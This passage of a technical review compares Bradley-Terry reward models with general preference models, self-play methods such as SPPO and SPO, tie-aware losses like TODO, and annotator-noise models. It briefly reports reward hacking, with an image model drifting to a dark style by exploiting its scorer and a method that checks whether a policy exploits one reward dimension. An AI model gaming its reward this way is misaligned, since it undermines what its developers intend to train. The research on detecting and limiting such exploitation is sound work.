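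SPPO's bounded payoff might also help, since a response can't gain much more once it wins nearly every comparison. This limits the damage when the judge gives one response an absurdly high reward. Comparing SPPO with GPO, which uses unbounded reward differences when the judge is BT, is a rough test of this. GPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in five of six comparisons, covering two BT judges over three rounds. SPPO won the other, the last round with the 8B judge, by 42.55% to 40.37%. Large gains therefore don't require a bounded payoff, although it may prevent some late deterioration. GPO may also take larger steps, because preference scores vary more than win probabilities. *S-SPPO* (2026) addresses a different weakness of SPPO's payoff by adjusting the preference margin for how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

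Other game-based methods don't depend on cycles either. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) draws pairs of responses from the current model and uses a preference oracle, which can be a BT model, to label the winner of each pair. If each prompt supplies only one pair per round, a scalar reward could produce every label in that round. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the method to several opponents. With a BT judge and no drift penalty, the highest-reward response is the best reply to every opponent, so adding opponents doesn't change which responses are best.

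*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a much larger improvement with a GPM judge. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its method reaches a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval, 14.59 points higher than a BT reward model with GRPO, which samples a group of responses and scores each one relative to the group. This compares a transitive judge with one that can represent cycles, but the training method changes as well. The new method calculates a separate advantage for each dimension of the GPM. It also checks for signs that the model is exploiting a single dimension, then reweights the dimensions and limits further drift.

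Zhang and colleagues' GPO runs also used GPM judges and the same starting model, but ended at 37.74% and 38.98%. The 56.51% is therefore more likely to come from the new training method than from the GPM judge alone, though differences between the judges may contribute. Several scalar rewards, one for each dimension, could use the same safeguards without representing any cycle.

### Benchmarks with a fixed opponent

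AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each answer with one fixed reference answer, and MT-Bench grades each answer on its own. On all three benchmarks, each answer to a given prompt has a single expected score, so the best strategy is to give the answer with the highest expected score.

A Nash equilibrium solves a different problem, because it protects against every possible opponent. In the example with three groups of people, suppose the reference model always gives response 1. A model that always gives response 2 wins 65% of the comparisons, while the equilibrium mixture wins only 50%. But no opponent can beat the mixture, whereas response 3 beats response 2 by 67.5% to 32.5%. Direct contests between the trained models, with human judges and a range of opponents, would better test whether a cyclic judge provides that protection.

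## Self-play on simulated preferences of known structure

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the preferences and so knows in advance whether they contain cycles, which nobody knows for human preferences. Any gain that appears without cycles must have another cause. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) tested a self-play method on four kinds of artificial preference, only one of which contains cycles. The method matched or beat a BT reward model on the three without cycles as well. Much of its advantage probably comes from using the true preferences directly, while the BT baseline has to learn a reward from them.

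### Turning wins into a reward

Swamy and colleagues' Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) is a different method from SPPO, despite the similar name. Wu and colleagues note that SPO does not deal with the efficient fine-tuning of language models. Swamy and colleagues mostly used it to control simulated robots. The preference function judges trajectories instead of responses, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task.

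Each round of SPO has four steps:

1. The current policy produces a new trajectory.
2. The preference function compares it with the last B trajectories and returns +1 for each win and −1 for each loss.
3. The average of these results becomes the trajectory's reward, and SPO divides it equally among the steps.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and the new trajectory replaces the oldest of the B.

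With B = 100, a trajectory that beats 80 of its rivals gets a reward of (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. As in SPPO, the reward depends on the current policy, so the same trajectory would get a lower one later in training.

SPO builds on the two-player game from the previous section. Swamy and colleagues prove that one learner playing against itself is enough to find the Nash equilibrium. The guarantee covers the average of the policies produced during training, so the last policy may still be far from the equilibrium.

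### What the baseline has to learn

The baseline trains a BT reward model while the agent learns. The model scores each step from its state and action, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its step scores. It learns from comparisons between trajectories in the agent's replay buffer, a store of past experience. Its scores then serve as the rewards for the stored steps.

To make the baseline strong, Swamy and colleagues swept its learning rates and update rules, gave both methods policy and value networks of the same size, and let both query the preference function throughout training. They say the methods differ only in how they estimate a trajectory's reward.

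But this one difference has several parts. SPO never trains a preference model, so it has no model errors, whereas the baseline must generalise from its training comparisons and compute its judgement as a sum of step scores. A direct test of BT against a general preference model would train both on the same comparisons and then run the same self-play algorithm with each as the judge.

### Preferences that follow a true reward

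The easiest condition uses robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which each have a true reward. The trajectory with the higher total reward always wins, so the preferences contain no cycles. The baseline's assumption about step scores is also correct, because the total is the sum of the rewards at each step.

Over 10 random seeds, SPO learned at least as fast as the baseline, and faster on some tasks. On one task, where a one-legged robot must learn to stand, the baseline hardly improved. SPO also made fewer calls to the preference function in this condition, about 1 million compared with the baseline's 2.5 million.

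Swamy and colleagues attribute the baseline's failure on the standing task to the difficulty of learning from whole trajectories. A comparison shows which trajectory was better but not which of its steps made the difference. When they used the reward model to compare shorter snippets, it did better in some environments and worse in others, so this difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

They also connect SPO's speed to a theorem. If one policy beats all others by a clear enough margin, SPO's error after T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, which is faster than the usual 1/√T. But they say this rate matches that of standard methods, so it can explain why SPO does no worse than those methods when there are no cycles, but not why it would do better.

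### Reversed labels

In the noisy condition, the preference function follows the true reward but reverses each verdict with a fixed probability. Like the random label flips in the first section, these reversals violate the BT model but cannot create a majority cycle if the probability is below one half.

SPO handles this noise by averaging. If a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, a trajectory that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 74%, and one that should win half still wins half. Swamy and colleagues used 100 rivals per trajectory in this condition, so the reversed verdicts add a standard error of about 4 percentage points to each win rate, well below the 24-point gap between these two trajectories.

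The size of SPO's advantage here is uncertain, though a cycle could not have produced it. One version of the paper reports that SPO tolerates more noise, with the probability of a reversal having to rise by about 0.1 on average before SPO falls to the baseline's level. The version published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning describes the two methods as comparable under noise.

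### Preferences over whole trajectories

SPO has a much clearer advantage when the preferences depend on the order of events. Here, the agent should earn as much reward as possible during the first three-quarters of a trajectory but keep its return in the last quarter below a threshold. SPO consistently reached the level that Swamy and colleagues treat as evidence of this behaviour, while the baseline never did.

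The goal doesn't require cyclic preferences. Scoring each trajectory by its return over the first three-quarters, with a large penalty for crossing the threshold at the end, would put all trajectories in a consistent order. A BT model that took the whole trajectory as input could learn these scores.

The baseline can't account for the order of steps, because it scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Suppose one robot runs for the first three-quarters of the time and then stands still, while another stands still for the first quarter and then runs. If both go through the same states and actions in a different order, the baseline gives them the same total, although only the first does what the task asks.

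This restriction has no close counterpart in the language-model experiments described so far. Their BT reward models score complete responses, so they can reward a good opening and penalise a bad ending. SPO's win in this condition is therefore no reason to expect a general preference model to beat BT on text.

### Cycles from mixed subpopulations

For the cyclic condition, Swamy and colleagues used a problem with three options and three groups of people. Each group has an opinion about only one pair, as in the example by Munos and colleagues. Suppose 20% of people prefer option 1 to 2, 50% prefer 2 to 3, and 30% prefer 3 to 1. If people with no opinion about a pair split evenly, the majorities are 60%, 75% and 65%, which form a cycle. The equilibrium probabilities are 50% for option 1, 30% for option 2 and 20% for option 3, each equal to the share of people who have no opinion about that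 option.

The team varied the group sizes and trained for 50 million steps, with 1,000 rivals per comparison. Averaged over training, SPO's choices matched the equilibrium almost exactly. The baseline always settled on a single option.

Swamy and colleagues point out that ordinary reward-based training might also reach the equilibrium on average if it collected new comparisons from the current policy often enough, so the baseline's failure does not establish that one score per option is too few.

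BT ranks the options exactly as SPO does if it can give each option any reward and is fitted to comparisons between pairs drawn from the current policy. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate against the policy equals its true win rate. The predicted rate rises with the option's reward, so BT ranks options by their true win rate against the policy, as SPO does. In the example, when the policy chooses all three options equally often, option 2 gets the highest reward. Once the policy mostly chooses option 2, a newly fitted reward ranks option 1 first. At the equilibrium, every option wins half the time against the policy, and all the rewards are equal.

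In practice this didn't work. The team updated the reward model once every 16 policy updates. With less frequent updates and a weaker incentive to vary its choices, the policy converged early on an arbitrary option, while more frequent updates made training unstable. The failure may therefore come partly from the reward model lagging behind the policy, not from the BT formula alone.

A second cyclic task uses a simulated four-legged robot on a flat plane. A trajectory loses to those that end in the 45-degree slice of the plane just ahead of it. Ending farther from the centre is also better, up to a limit. Over training, the robot's final position moved around a circle of radius 10. Swamy and colleagues could not calculate the exact equilibrium, but by symmetry it should cover all directions evenly. The average over training did so.

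At any one time, though, the robot seems to have favoured one direction, so a rival slightly further round the circle could beat it. The language-model experiments in the previous section tested the latest policy after each round, not an average over training. If their judges' preferences had strong cycles, the tested policy could be just as easy to beat.

### A win rate can help without a cycle

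When preferences follow a true reward, the preference function is already a transitive judge, so SPO's results in that condition agree with the evidence that self-play works with a BT judge. They don't show whether a learned reward would also do better if SPO used it only to decide wins and losses.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) includes almost exactly that control, training a text-to-image model in two ways with the same scalar scorer. In the first run, the model maximises the score. In the second, the scorer compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is its share of wins. Maximising the score made the images drift towards a dark style, a sign that the model was exploiting the scorer. Using win rates substantially reduced the drift, even though wins decided by a single score cannot form a cycle.

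A likely reason is that win rates don't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, which limits the damage from an absurdly high score. SPPO's bounded payoff may have the same effect. The comparison covers only one task and one scorer, but unlike Swamy and colleagues' baseline, it changes the form of reward while keeping the underlying model the same.

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than the image experiment. It generated artificial preferences from the true rewards in six robot tasks and trained an algorithm called DFA on them. DFA's learning curves were smoother than those of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that used the rewards directly. The paper attributes this to preference pairs filtering out noise, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

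### From robots to language models

SPO's queue works because every trajectory attempts the same task. Responses to different prompts can't be compared this way, so a language model has to produce at least two responses to each prompt. Swamy and colleagues describe this version but leave tests on language models to future work.

The preference function is harder to replace. A million comparisons are too many to collect from people during a training run, so developers would normally use a trained judge, whose errors then enter the reward. The simulated function also gives consistent verdicts when the order of two trajectories is swapped, while a trained judge may not. *Think Before You Score* reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a language model used to judge generated visual content, was inconsistent across the two orders on 54.7% of pairs, though its overall accuracy was similar in both.

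Win rates within a group also make progress hard to see. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that they always add up to the same total, so no policy can raise the group's average reward. GRPO still changes the policy in response to them, and it amplifies their effect by a factor of K/(K − 1) for a group of K responses, or about 14% for a group of eight. Only a test against outside opponents can show whether the model is improving, getting worse or going round in a cycle.

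### Later simulations

More recent simulations have studied cycles without isolating their effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) built cyclic preferences for a robot arm and a two-legged walker. For the walker, height beats speed, speed beats stability, and stability beats height. The paper's method, HPI, and a clipped variant learned more efficiently than SPPO, but all three used the same preferences, so the difference comes from the algorithms. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also tests an equilibrium-seeking method on artificial preference games, with competitive results. In their artificial datasets, Huang and colleagues add a dominant response to a cycle, which changes the cycle's structure but not its strength.

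*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) divides preferences into four kinds: those that fit BT, those that follow some other reward model, those with cycles but also a response that beats every other, and those with no such response. Swamy and colleagues' experiments do not include the third kind. Their noisy robot preferences are of the second kind, and their three-option cycles are of the fourth. The third kind would be a useful test because its cycles cannot change the equilibrium. If SPO's lead over BT were just as large there, a better equilibrium could not explain it.

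None of these studies varies the strength of cycles while holding the noise fixed. Changing the group sizes in the three-option problem also changes the majorities. One could instead simulate many prompts with three responses each and give every pair a 67% majority. On some prompts, response 1 beats 2 and 3, and 2 beats 3. On the others, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, which forms a cycle. Every pair is then equally noisy, and the experimenter can raise the share of cyclic prompts from zero to 100%. If cycles explain a general preference model's lead over BT, the lead should grow with that share. Any lead already present at zero must come from something else.

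## Models that add ties to Bradley-Terry

Annotators often find two responses equally good, but BT has no outcome for a tie, so anyone training a BT model must discard tied pairs or pick a winner. Picking a winner can produce preferences that don't fit the BT formula without creating a cycle, and a general preference model could gain an advantage over BT by fitting them. Results from models that add a tie outcome to BT give an idea of how large that advantage might be. Their reported gains are about as large as those of GPM and HRC over a well-trained BT baseline, but only a small part seems to come from modelling ties.

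### Dropped, forced or split

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) counted the ties in some widely used preference data. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave both responses the same score in 17.0% of 383,000 pairs. In a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, 29.4% were ties.

Many developers drop tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta discarded pairs of similar responses when it trained Llama 3. Other developers keep tied pairs and name a winner. For example, a popular version of UltraFeedback labels a winner in every pair, although 12.1% of its pairs have equal scores. If the winners are picked at random, three tied responses with one label per pair will appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time. Developers can also label a tied pair 0.5, as *RENEW* (2026) describes for comparisons of recorded behaviour.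 Bradley-Terry then learns the same rewards on average as it would from random labels, with less noise.

### Two formulas for a tie

Write d for the reward difference r(a) − r(b). Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. Their model gives

- P(a wins) = 1/(1 + θe^(−d))
- P(b wins) = 1/(1 + θe^d)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The tie parameter θ is at least 1, and its logarithm is the judge's threshold. At θ = 1 ties never happen and the model is BT.

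Davidson (1970) instead wanted the odds of a win against a loss to depend only on the two rewards, as they do in BT. In his model,

- P(a wins) = e^(d/2)/(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)
- P(tie) = 2ν/(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

and b wins otherwise. The tie parameter ν is zero or more, and ν = 0 gives BT.

Chen and colleagues set θ = 3 and ν = 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. The outcomes below use those values and a reward difference of 1.

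| Model | a wins | Tie | b wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 73.1% | – | 26.9% |
| Rao-Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |

Both models still assign each response a single reward, and the response with the higher reward always wins more often than it loses, so neither model can represent a majority cycle.

Whether ties violate Bradley-Terry depends on which model is true and on how the developer handles ties. For example, if three responses have reward differences of 1, 1 and 2, the preference scores that remain in the binary labels are also 1, 1 and 2.

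| Treatment of ties | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.47, 1.47, 2.80 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Decided by coin toss | 0.77, 0.77, 1.61 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |

BT requires the first two scores to add up to the third. Under Davidson's model they do in both rows, although the coin toss halves every reward. With other values of ν, the coin toss would make BT fail slightly. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that dropping ties is harmless here because Davidson's formula treats whether a pair ties separately from which response wins. The Rao-Kupper formula mixes the two, so BT fails slightly in both rows.

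Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove in general that when ties follow the Rao-Kupper model and are broken by coin toss, BT underestimates every reward difference, by at most ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.51 when θ = 3. The estimate still rises with the true difference, so BT ranks the responses in the right order. The forced labels therefore satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (SST), and with balanced data and plenty of labels, a general preference model could predict the probabilities better than BT but could not pick the winner more often.

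### How TODO trains on ties

Guo and colleagues use the Rao-Kupper model in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as β × ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], where π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. If μ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, standard DPO minimises −ln σ(μ), which is the BT loss.

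TODO uses a different loss for each kind of pair, with α = ln θ:

- for a clear preference, −ln σ(μ − α)
- for a tie, −ln[(e^(2α) − 1)/((1 + e^(μ+α))(1 + e^(−μ+α)))]

The tie loss is lowest at μ = 0, where the two tied responses have equal rewards and the pair has no effect on training. If one response has a higher reward, training lowers its probability and raises the other's. DPO, by contrast, keeps increasing the difference between their rewards.

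The team drew training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and counted a pair as tied if GPT-4's weighted quality scores for the two responses were equal. Ties made up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of each set. The team trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B with both methods, using α = 0.5, and tested them on RewardBench. Each score below is the mean of five categories, the four described earlier and Prior, which comes from older preference datasets.

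| Share of ties in training | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.03 | 73.64 | 74.96 | 76.01 |
| 10% | 71.87 | 73.66 | 74.45 | 76.81 |
| 20% | 71.66 | 72.58 | 74.95 | 75.97 |
| 30% | 69.23 | 72.53 | 74.59 | 75.45 |

TODO leads in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. But it also leads by 2.6 points on Mistral and 1.1 on Llama when the training set contains no ties. Those runs use only the loss for clear preferences, which differs from DPO's only by the margin α, so that part of the gain is unrelated to ties.

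The gain also comes almost entirely from one category, Prior, where TODO raises the score by 4.9 to 11.8 points. Averaged over the other four categories, its lead ranges from −1.8 to +1.5 points across the eight comparisons, with a mean of zero.

The DPO baseline may have been unstable too. Mistral averaged 69.3 on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning before preference training. After DPO, it averaged 66.2 with no ties, 70.6 with 10% ties, 70.8 with 20% and 65.6 with 30%. It is hard to see why 10% or 20% ties would raise DPO's average by more than four points and 30% would erase the gain. TODO's largest leads over DPO on these tests, 4.8 and 1.8 points, came in the two cases where DPO lowered Mistral's average.

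### Modelling ties or just dropping them

A fairer test compares tie modelling with dropping the ties. Guo and colleagues report the figures for this comparison for Mistral on two datasets: UltraFeedback, with 20% ties, and Chatarena, a set of human votes with 17% ties. Each cell gives accuracy on 1,500 test pairs.

| Treatment of ties in training | UltraFeedback | Chatarena |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 76.40 | 77.47 |
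| DPO, ties given a winner | 75.00 | 76.33 |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 76.40 | 78.47 |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 76.87 | 77.87 |

Giving ties a winner lowers DPO's score by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Modelling ties recovers the loss and adds zero to one point over leaving them out, which is within the standard error of a single score (about 1.1 points). The comparison slightly disadvantages TODO, because every training set had 20,000 pairs and the sets without ties therefore contained more clear preferences. In practice, a developer who drops ties has less data.

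The values of α also suggest that it works more as a training setting than as a description of how often people see a tie. At α = 0.1, two equally good responses have only a 5% chance of tying under the model, yet this value did best on a dataset where 17% of all pairs tie. At α = 0.5, the chance is 24%, so a tie is never the most likely outcome.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar result in translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse. With a Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss, the tied pairs did no harm. The best results were about as good as those of DPO without tied pairs, and the trained model stayed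 closer to its starting point.

Liu and colleagues report larger effects, though on weaker evidence. They asked two language models to identify ties in a dataset of over 160,000 response pairs. Llama 3 70B judged the responses equally good in 847 pairs (about 0.5%), and Qwen2 72B did so in 3,553 (about 2%). The team then raised the share of ties in the training data and compared a Rao-Kupper version of DPO with the ordinary one. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share grew, and its lead was clearest when all the training pairs were ties. But ordinary DPO then learns from nearly random labels, so the result mostly confirms that treating ties as preferences is a bad idea. In a simulation with known rewards, the BT model's average error in reward differences was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the tie model's.

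### Compared with the gains of general preference models

Taken at face value, TODO's gains of 0.9 to 3.3 points on RewardBench match or exceed those of the two-dimensional GPM, which beat BT by 1.2 and 0.7 points when Huang and colleagues retrained both. HRC's gains of 1.7 and 0.85 points on RewardBench 2 are in the same range. A change that keeps one score per response can therefore improve results on these benchmarks as much as one that allows cycles.

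The figures do not show that ties explain the gains of GPM and HRC. TODO's scores come from language models trained with DPO on 20,000 pairs, while GPM and HRC are separate reward models trained on about 80,000 pairs from a different dataset. The base models also differ, and the BT baselines for GPM started from higher scores on Llama, which leaves less room for improvement. GPM's RewardBench average excludes the Prior category, and without that category TODO has no average gain. A direct comparison would require training BT, a tie model and GPM from the same base model on the same pairs, with the ties marked, which none of these teams did.

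### How a general preference model could profit from ties

Like BT, GPM and HRC have no tie outcome, so all three receive a tied pair as a winner and a loser. GPM and HRC could still handle tied pairs better than BT.

One possible reason is that their scores are bounded. The BT loss keeps falling as the winner's margin grows, so even when two responses are equally good, a BT network can lower the loss by heavily rewarding an incidental difference between them, such as a turn of phrase. It may then reward the same feature on other prompts. Bounded scores limit how much a model can lower its loss this way. But GPM's bound is loose. At its usual temperature, GPM can still predict win rates above 99.99%, and the loss is close to zero well before that point.

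Huang and colleagues separately removed HRC's reward clipping and the unit-length constraint on its vectors, which gives a rough test of whether bounded scores help with ties. In the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, removing clipping changed the number of correct prompts by +1, −3, −1 and 0 across the four configurations, and removing the unit-length constraint changed it by −1, 0, +1 and 0. If bounded scores help with ties, the effect is too small to see among 102 prompts.

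A second possibility is that some responses are hard to compare. Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 20% of comparisons and call the other 80% ties, and the same holds for A and C. They never call B and C a tie, and prefer B 88% of the time. Nobody prefers B or C to A, so A is the best response. But if coin tosses decide the ties, A beats each of the others only 60% of the time. These are the win rates in Xing's triad, where BT ranks B first and a general preference model gets all three pairs right.

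Forced ties can therefore give a general preference model higher accuracy without any cycle, provided some pairs tie much more often than expected from their rewards. Dropping the ties would also fix this, because A wins every comparison that remains. Adding a single tie parameter would not fix it, because with balanced data Davidson's model ranks responses by their wins plus half their ties, which still puts B ahead of A, by 1.28 to 1.20.

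### Separating near-ties from clear pairs

One could check for this by asking several annotators about each test pair, letting them declare ties, and reporting results separately for near-tied and clear pairs. The annotators' labels should determine which pairs count as near-tied. Chen and colleagues had no tie labels for their summaries, so they used a DPO model's reward margins to find ties. Doing that in a comparison between preference models would be circular.

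Every model should score about 50% on true ties, so accuracy means little there and the size of the reward difference is more useful. Chen and colleagues report it for translation pairs that the models had not seen. Each cell gives the mean reward difference and its standard deviation, at β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
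| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson loss, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

DPO trained only on clear pairs assigns most tied pairs a preference probability near 0 or 1. The tie losses nearly remove these large margins while still using one reward per response. So if GPM had smaller margins than BT on near-tied pairs, that would not be evidence of cycles.

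An overall score can also hide a trade-off. Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper rule to classify the translation pairs as wins or ties. With this rule, training with ties raised accuracy on tied pairs from 33.1% to 71.7% but lowered it on pairs with a clear winner from 87.1% to 74.5%.

To test whether forced ties explain the lead of GPM or HRC over BT, researchers could train the models with and without those ties and measure the lead on clear pairs each time. If the lead disappears without the ties, it came from how the developers labelled them. If it remains, ties are not the cause, and unequal noise and cycles are both still possible explanations.

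## Scalar reward models that drop the Bradley-Terry likelihood or model the noise

Besides adding a tie outcome, researchers have replaced the BT loss, modelled how noisy each annotator is, and corrected labels before training. These methods all keep a single score per response, so none can represent a cycle, but some produce clear gains. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, an ordinary classifier usually beats BT when more than about 10% of the labels are wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the BT loss in *Skywork-Reward-V2* but cleaned the data, and improved on earlier BT models by much more than GPM or HRC does.

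### Learning only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly to pick the best one, a property they call order consistency. It doesn't need to predict preference probabilities correctly, because any increasing function of the true reward gives the same ranking.

The argument works for best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. It doesn't fully carry over to reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. There, the size of the reward gaps determines how far the language model's probabilities move, so two reward models that rank responses identically can train different language models.

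The alternative to BT splits each comparison into two separate examples. The winner gets the label 1 and the loser gets 0, and a classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and one response. If f is the log-odds that the classifier outputs, the loss for one comparison is

−ln σ(f(winner)) − ln σ(−f(loser)).

The classifier's input doesn't include the opponent that a response faced. The classifier estimates the chance that the response beats a typical opponent, and f then serves as the reward, so each response still has one score.

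Suppose BT holds, and responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 face opponents drawn equally from the same three rewards. They win 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, so f is 0.87, 0 and −0.87. The gaps shrink from 1 to 0.87, but the order is right. With balanced data and a separately fitted score for each response, BT also ranks by average win rate, so the two methods agree on the order and both get Xing's triad wrong. If the classifier does better in practice, the reason must be how the two methods learn from limited data.

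Because the classifier ignores the opponent, it can rank responses incorrectly. If a response with a reward of 1 always faces one with a reward of 0, it wins 73% of the time. If a response with a reward of 3 always faces one with a reward of 4, it wins 27% of the time. The classifier would therefore score the weaker response higher. BT avoids this error because it uses only the reward difference within each pair. Pairing responses at random, as Sun and colleagues mostly do, largely prevents the problem.

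They also prove that a model must order most pairs correctly if it agrees closely enough with noisy labels. But the proof guarantees the right order for more than half of the pairs only if the model disagrees with fewer than about 1.6% of labels. In all of their experiments, at least 5% of labels are wrong, and no model can get below 1.6% disagreement on new labels with that much noise, so only the experiments support the classifier.

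### More than 12,000 runs without a cycle

The experiments cover 12,960 combinations of six language models, two sets of prompts, three ways of choosing response pairs, six noise levels, four training-set sizes, three reward models and five random seeds. The language models are Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers. The prompts come from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets.

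This many runs are feasible because the reward models are small. Gemma 2B converts each prompt and response into a fixed list of numbers, and the reward model learns only from those. The first reward model is a three-layer network trained with the BT loss. The second is the same network trained with the classification loss, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the loss. The third is a classifier built from decision trees with the LightGBM library.

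An existing "golden" reward model replaces human annotators. It scores every response, and the simulated annotator prefers the higher-scoring one in a pair with probability σ(β × the gap in golden score). This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of β times the golden score, so the true preferences contain no cycles. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowers the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%, and most errors occur on pairs with close scores.

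For each test prompt, the reward model picks one of 500 responses, and the golden model measures how much better the chosen response is than the language model's usual output. The golden model gives each response a single score, so capturing cycles cannot improve a reward model's result on this test.

In the main comparison, both classifiers generally beat BT, but BT does better when fewer than 10% of labels are wrong. The classifiers' performance also drops less as the share of wrong labels rises. With β = 1, they lead at every training-set size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The paper shows these gaps in charts without giving exact figures.

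BT therefore performs worse than another scalar model even on data that fit the BT formula perfectly, so the cause can't be cycles, unequal noise or any other form of misspecification. A general preference model could likewise beat BT on noisy human labels for purely statistical reasons, such as a loss function that is less sensitive to errors.

Sun and colleagues don't establish why the classifier handles wrong labels better. Its smaller reward gaps may make it less likely to fit a wrong label with an extreme reward. When labels are clean, information about the opposing response may help more than this protection. Training settings could also matter, because the team used one default configuration for all experiments and did not tune BT separately. Tuning might close the gap, as a change in training settings may have done for the BT baseline on Gemma.

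The error rate in human labels is probably above 10%, where the classifier does better. Liu and colleagues had people relabel carefully verified pairs without help from language models, and the new labels matched the verified ones on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. If the verified labels are right, 19% to 24% of ordinary human labels are wrong. However, human errors may not be concentrated on close pairs, as the simulated errors are.

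The choice of pairs also affects the results. Two samples from one language model are often similar in quality, so a noisy annotator's choice between them is nearly random. Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts, which widens the average gap in reward. This improved the reward models, most of all when the two responses to each prompt were the middle two of ten ranked responses. Such comparisons may be much harder for people than for a golden model, since people would have to judge, say, a recipe against legal advice. But the experiment shows that reward models can improve substantially without any change to the preference model.

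### Careful and careless annotators

In these simulations, every annotator is equally reliable. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, allow reliability to vary. With a logistic link, annotator u chooses a over b with probability

p_u(a,b) = σ(γ_u × [r(a) − r(b)]).

All annotators share the reward r, but each has their own precision, γ_u. An annotator with a high γ_u usually picks the option with the higher reward, even when the gap is small, while one with γ_u near zero chooses almost at random.

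Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A careful annotator has γ = 2.4, a careless one has γ = 0.4, and each supplies half the labels on every pair. The sixfold difference in γ matches the range Xing found among people judging rotated bars.

| Pair | Careful | Careless | Pooled | Pooled preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 92% | 60% | 76% | 1.14 |
| 2 over 3 | 92% | 60% | 76% | 1.14 |
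| 1 over 3 | 99% | 69% | 84% | 1.66 |

The pooled votes do not fit BT, which requires the last score to be 2.28, even though each annotator follows BT exactly. The pooled votes still preserve the ranking, because both annotators favour the better response in every pair and symmetric noise cannot reverse a majority.

A two-entry GPM could fit all three pooled scores by placing the responses about 43° apart on its circle. The best BT fit predicts win rates of 72%, 72% and 87%. GPM would therefore predict the probabilities better, but both models would predict the same winners. They agree on the winners whenever the annotators split in the same proportions on every pair, because the pooled win rate then still rises with the gap in reward.

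The winners can change if the annotators label different pairs. Suppose the careful annotator labels only response 2 against response 3, and the careless one labels the other two pairs. Response 1 then wins 60% of the time against response 2 and 69% against response 3, for an average of 64%. Response 2 wins 40% against response 1 but 92% against response 3, for an average of 66%. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, BT therefore ranks response 2 first, the same kind of error as in Xing's triad. A general preference model would avoid this error, even though it comes from a careless annotator rather than a cycle.

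Estimating each annotator's precision corrects the ranking and keeps one reward per response. Xie and colleagues choose the rewards and precisions that make the recorded choices most likely:

1. Start with equal rewards and equal precisions.
2. Adjust the rewards to fit the choices better, and shift them so that they average zero.
3. Adjust each annotator's precision, and optionally rescale the precisions so that they average one.
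4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

Fixing the averages is necessary because doubling every reward and halving every precision would give the same probabilities.

This method gives more weight to careful annotators, whereas BT weights all annotators equally. When annotators' precisions are known, the information that one label carries about the reward gap is γ² × p × (1 − p), where γ is the annotator's precision and p is their chance of choosing correctly. In the example, with a gap of 1, the careful annotator's label carries about 11 times as much information as the careless annotator's.

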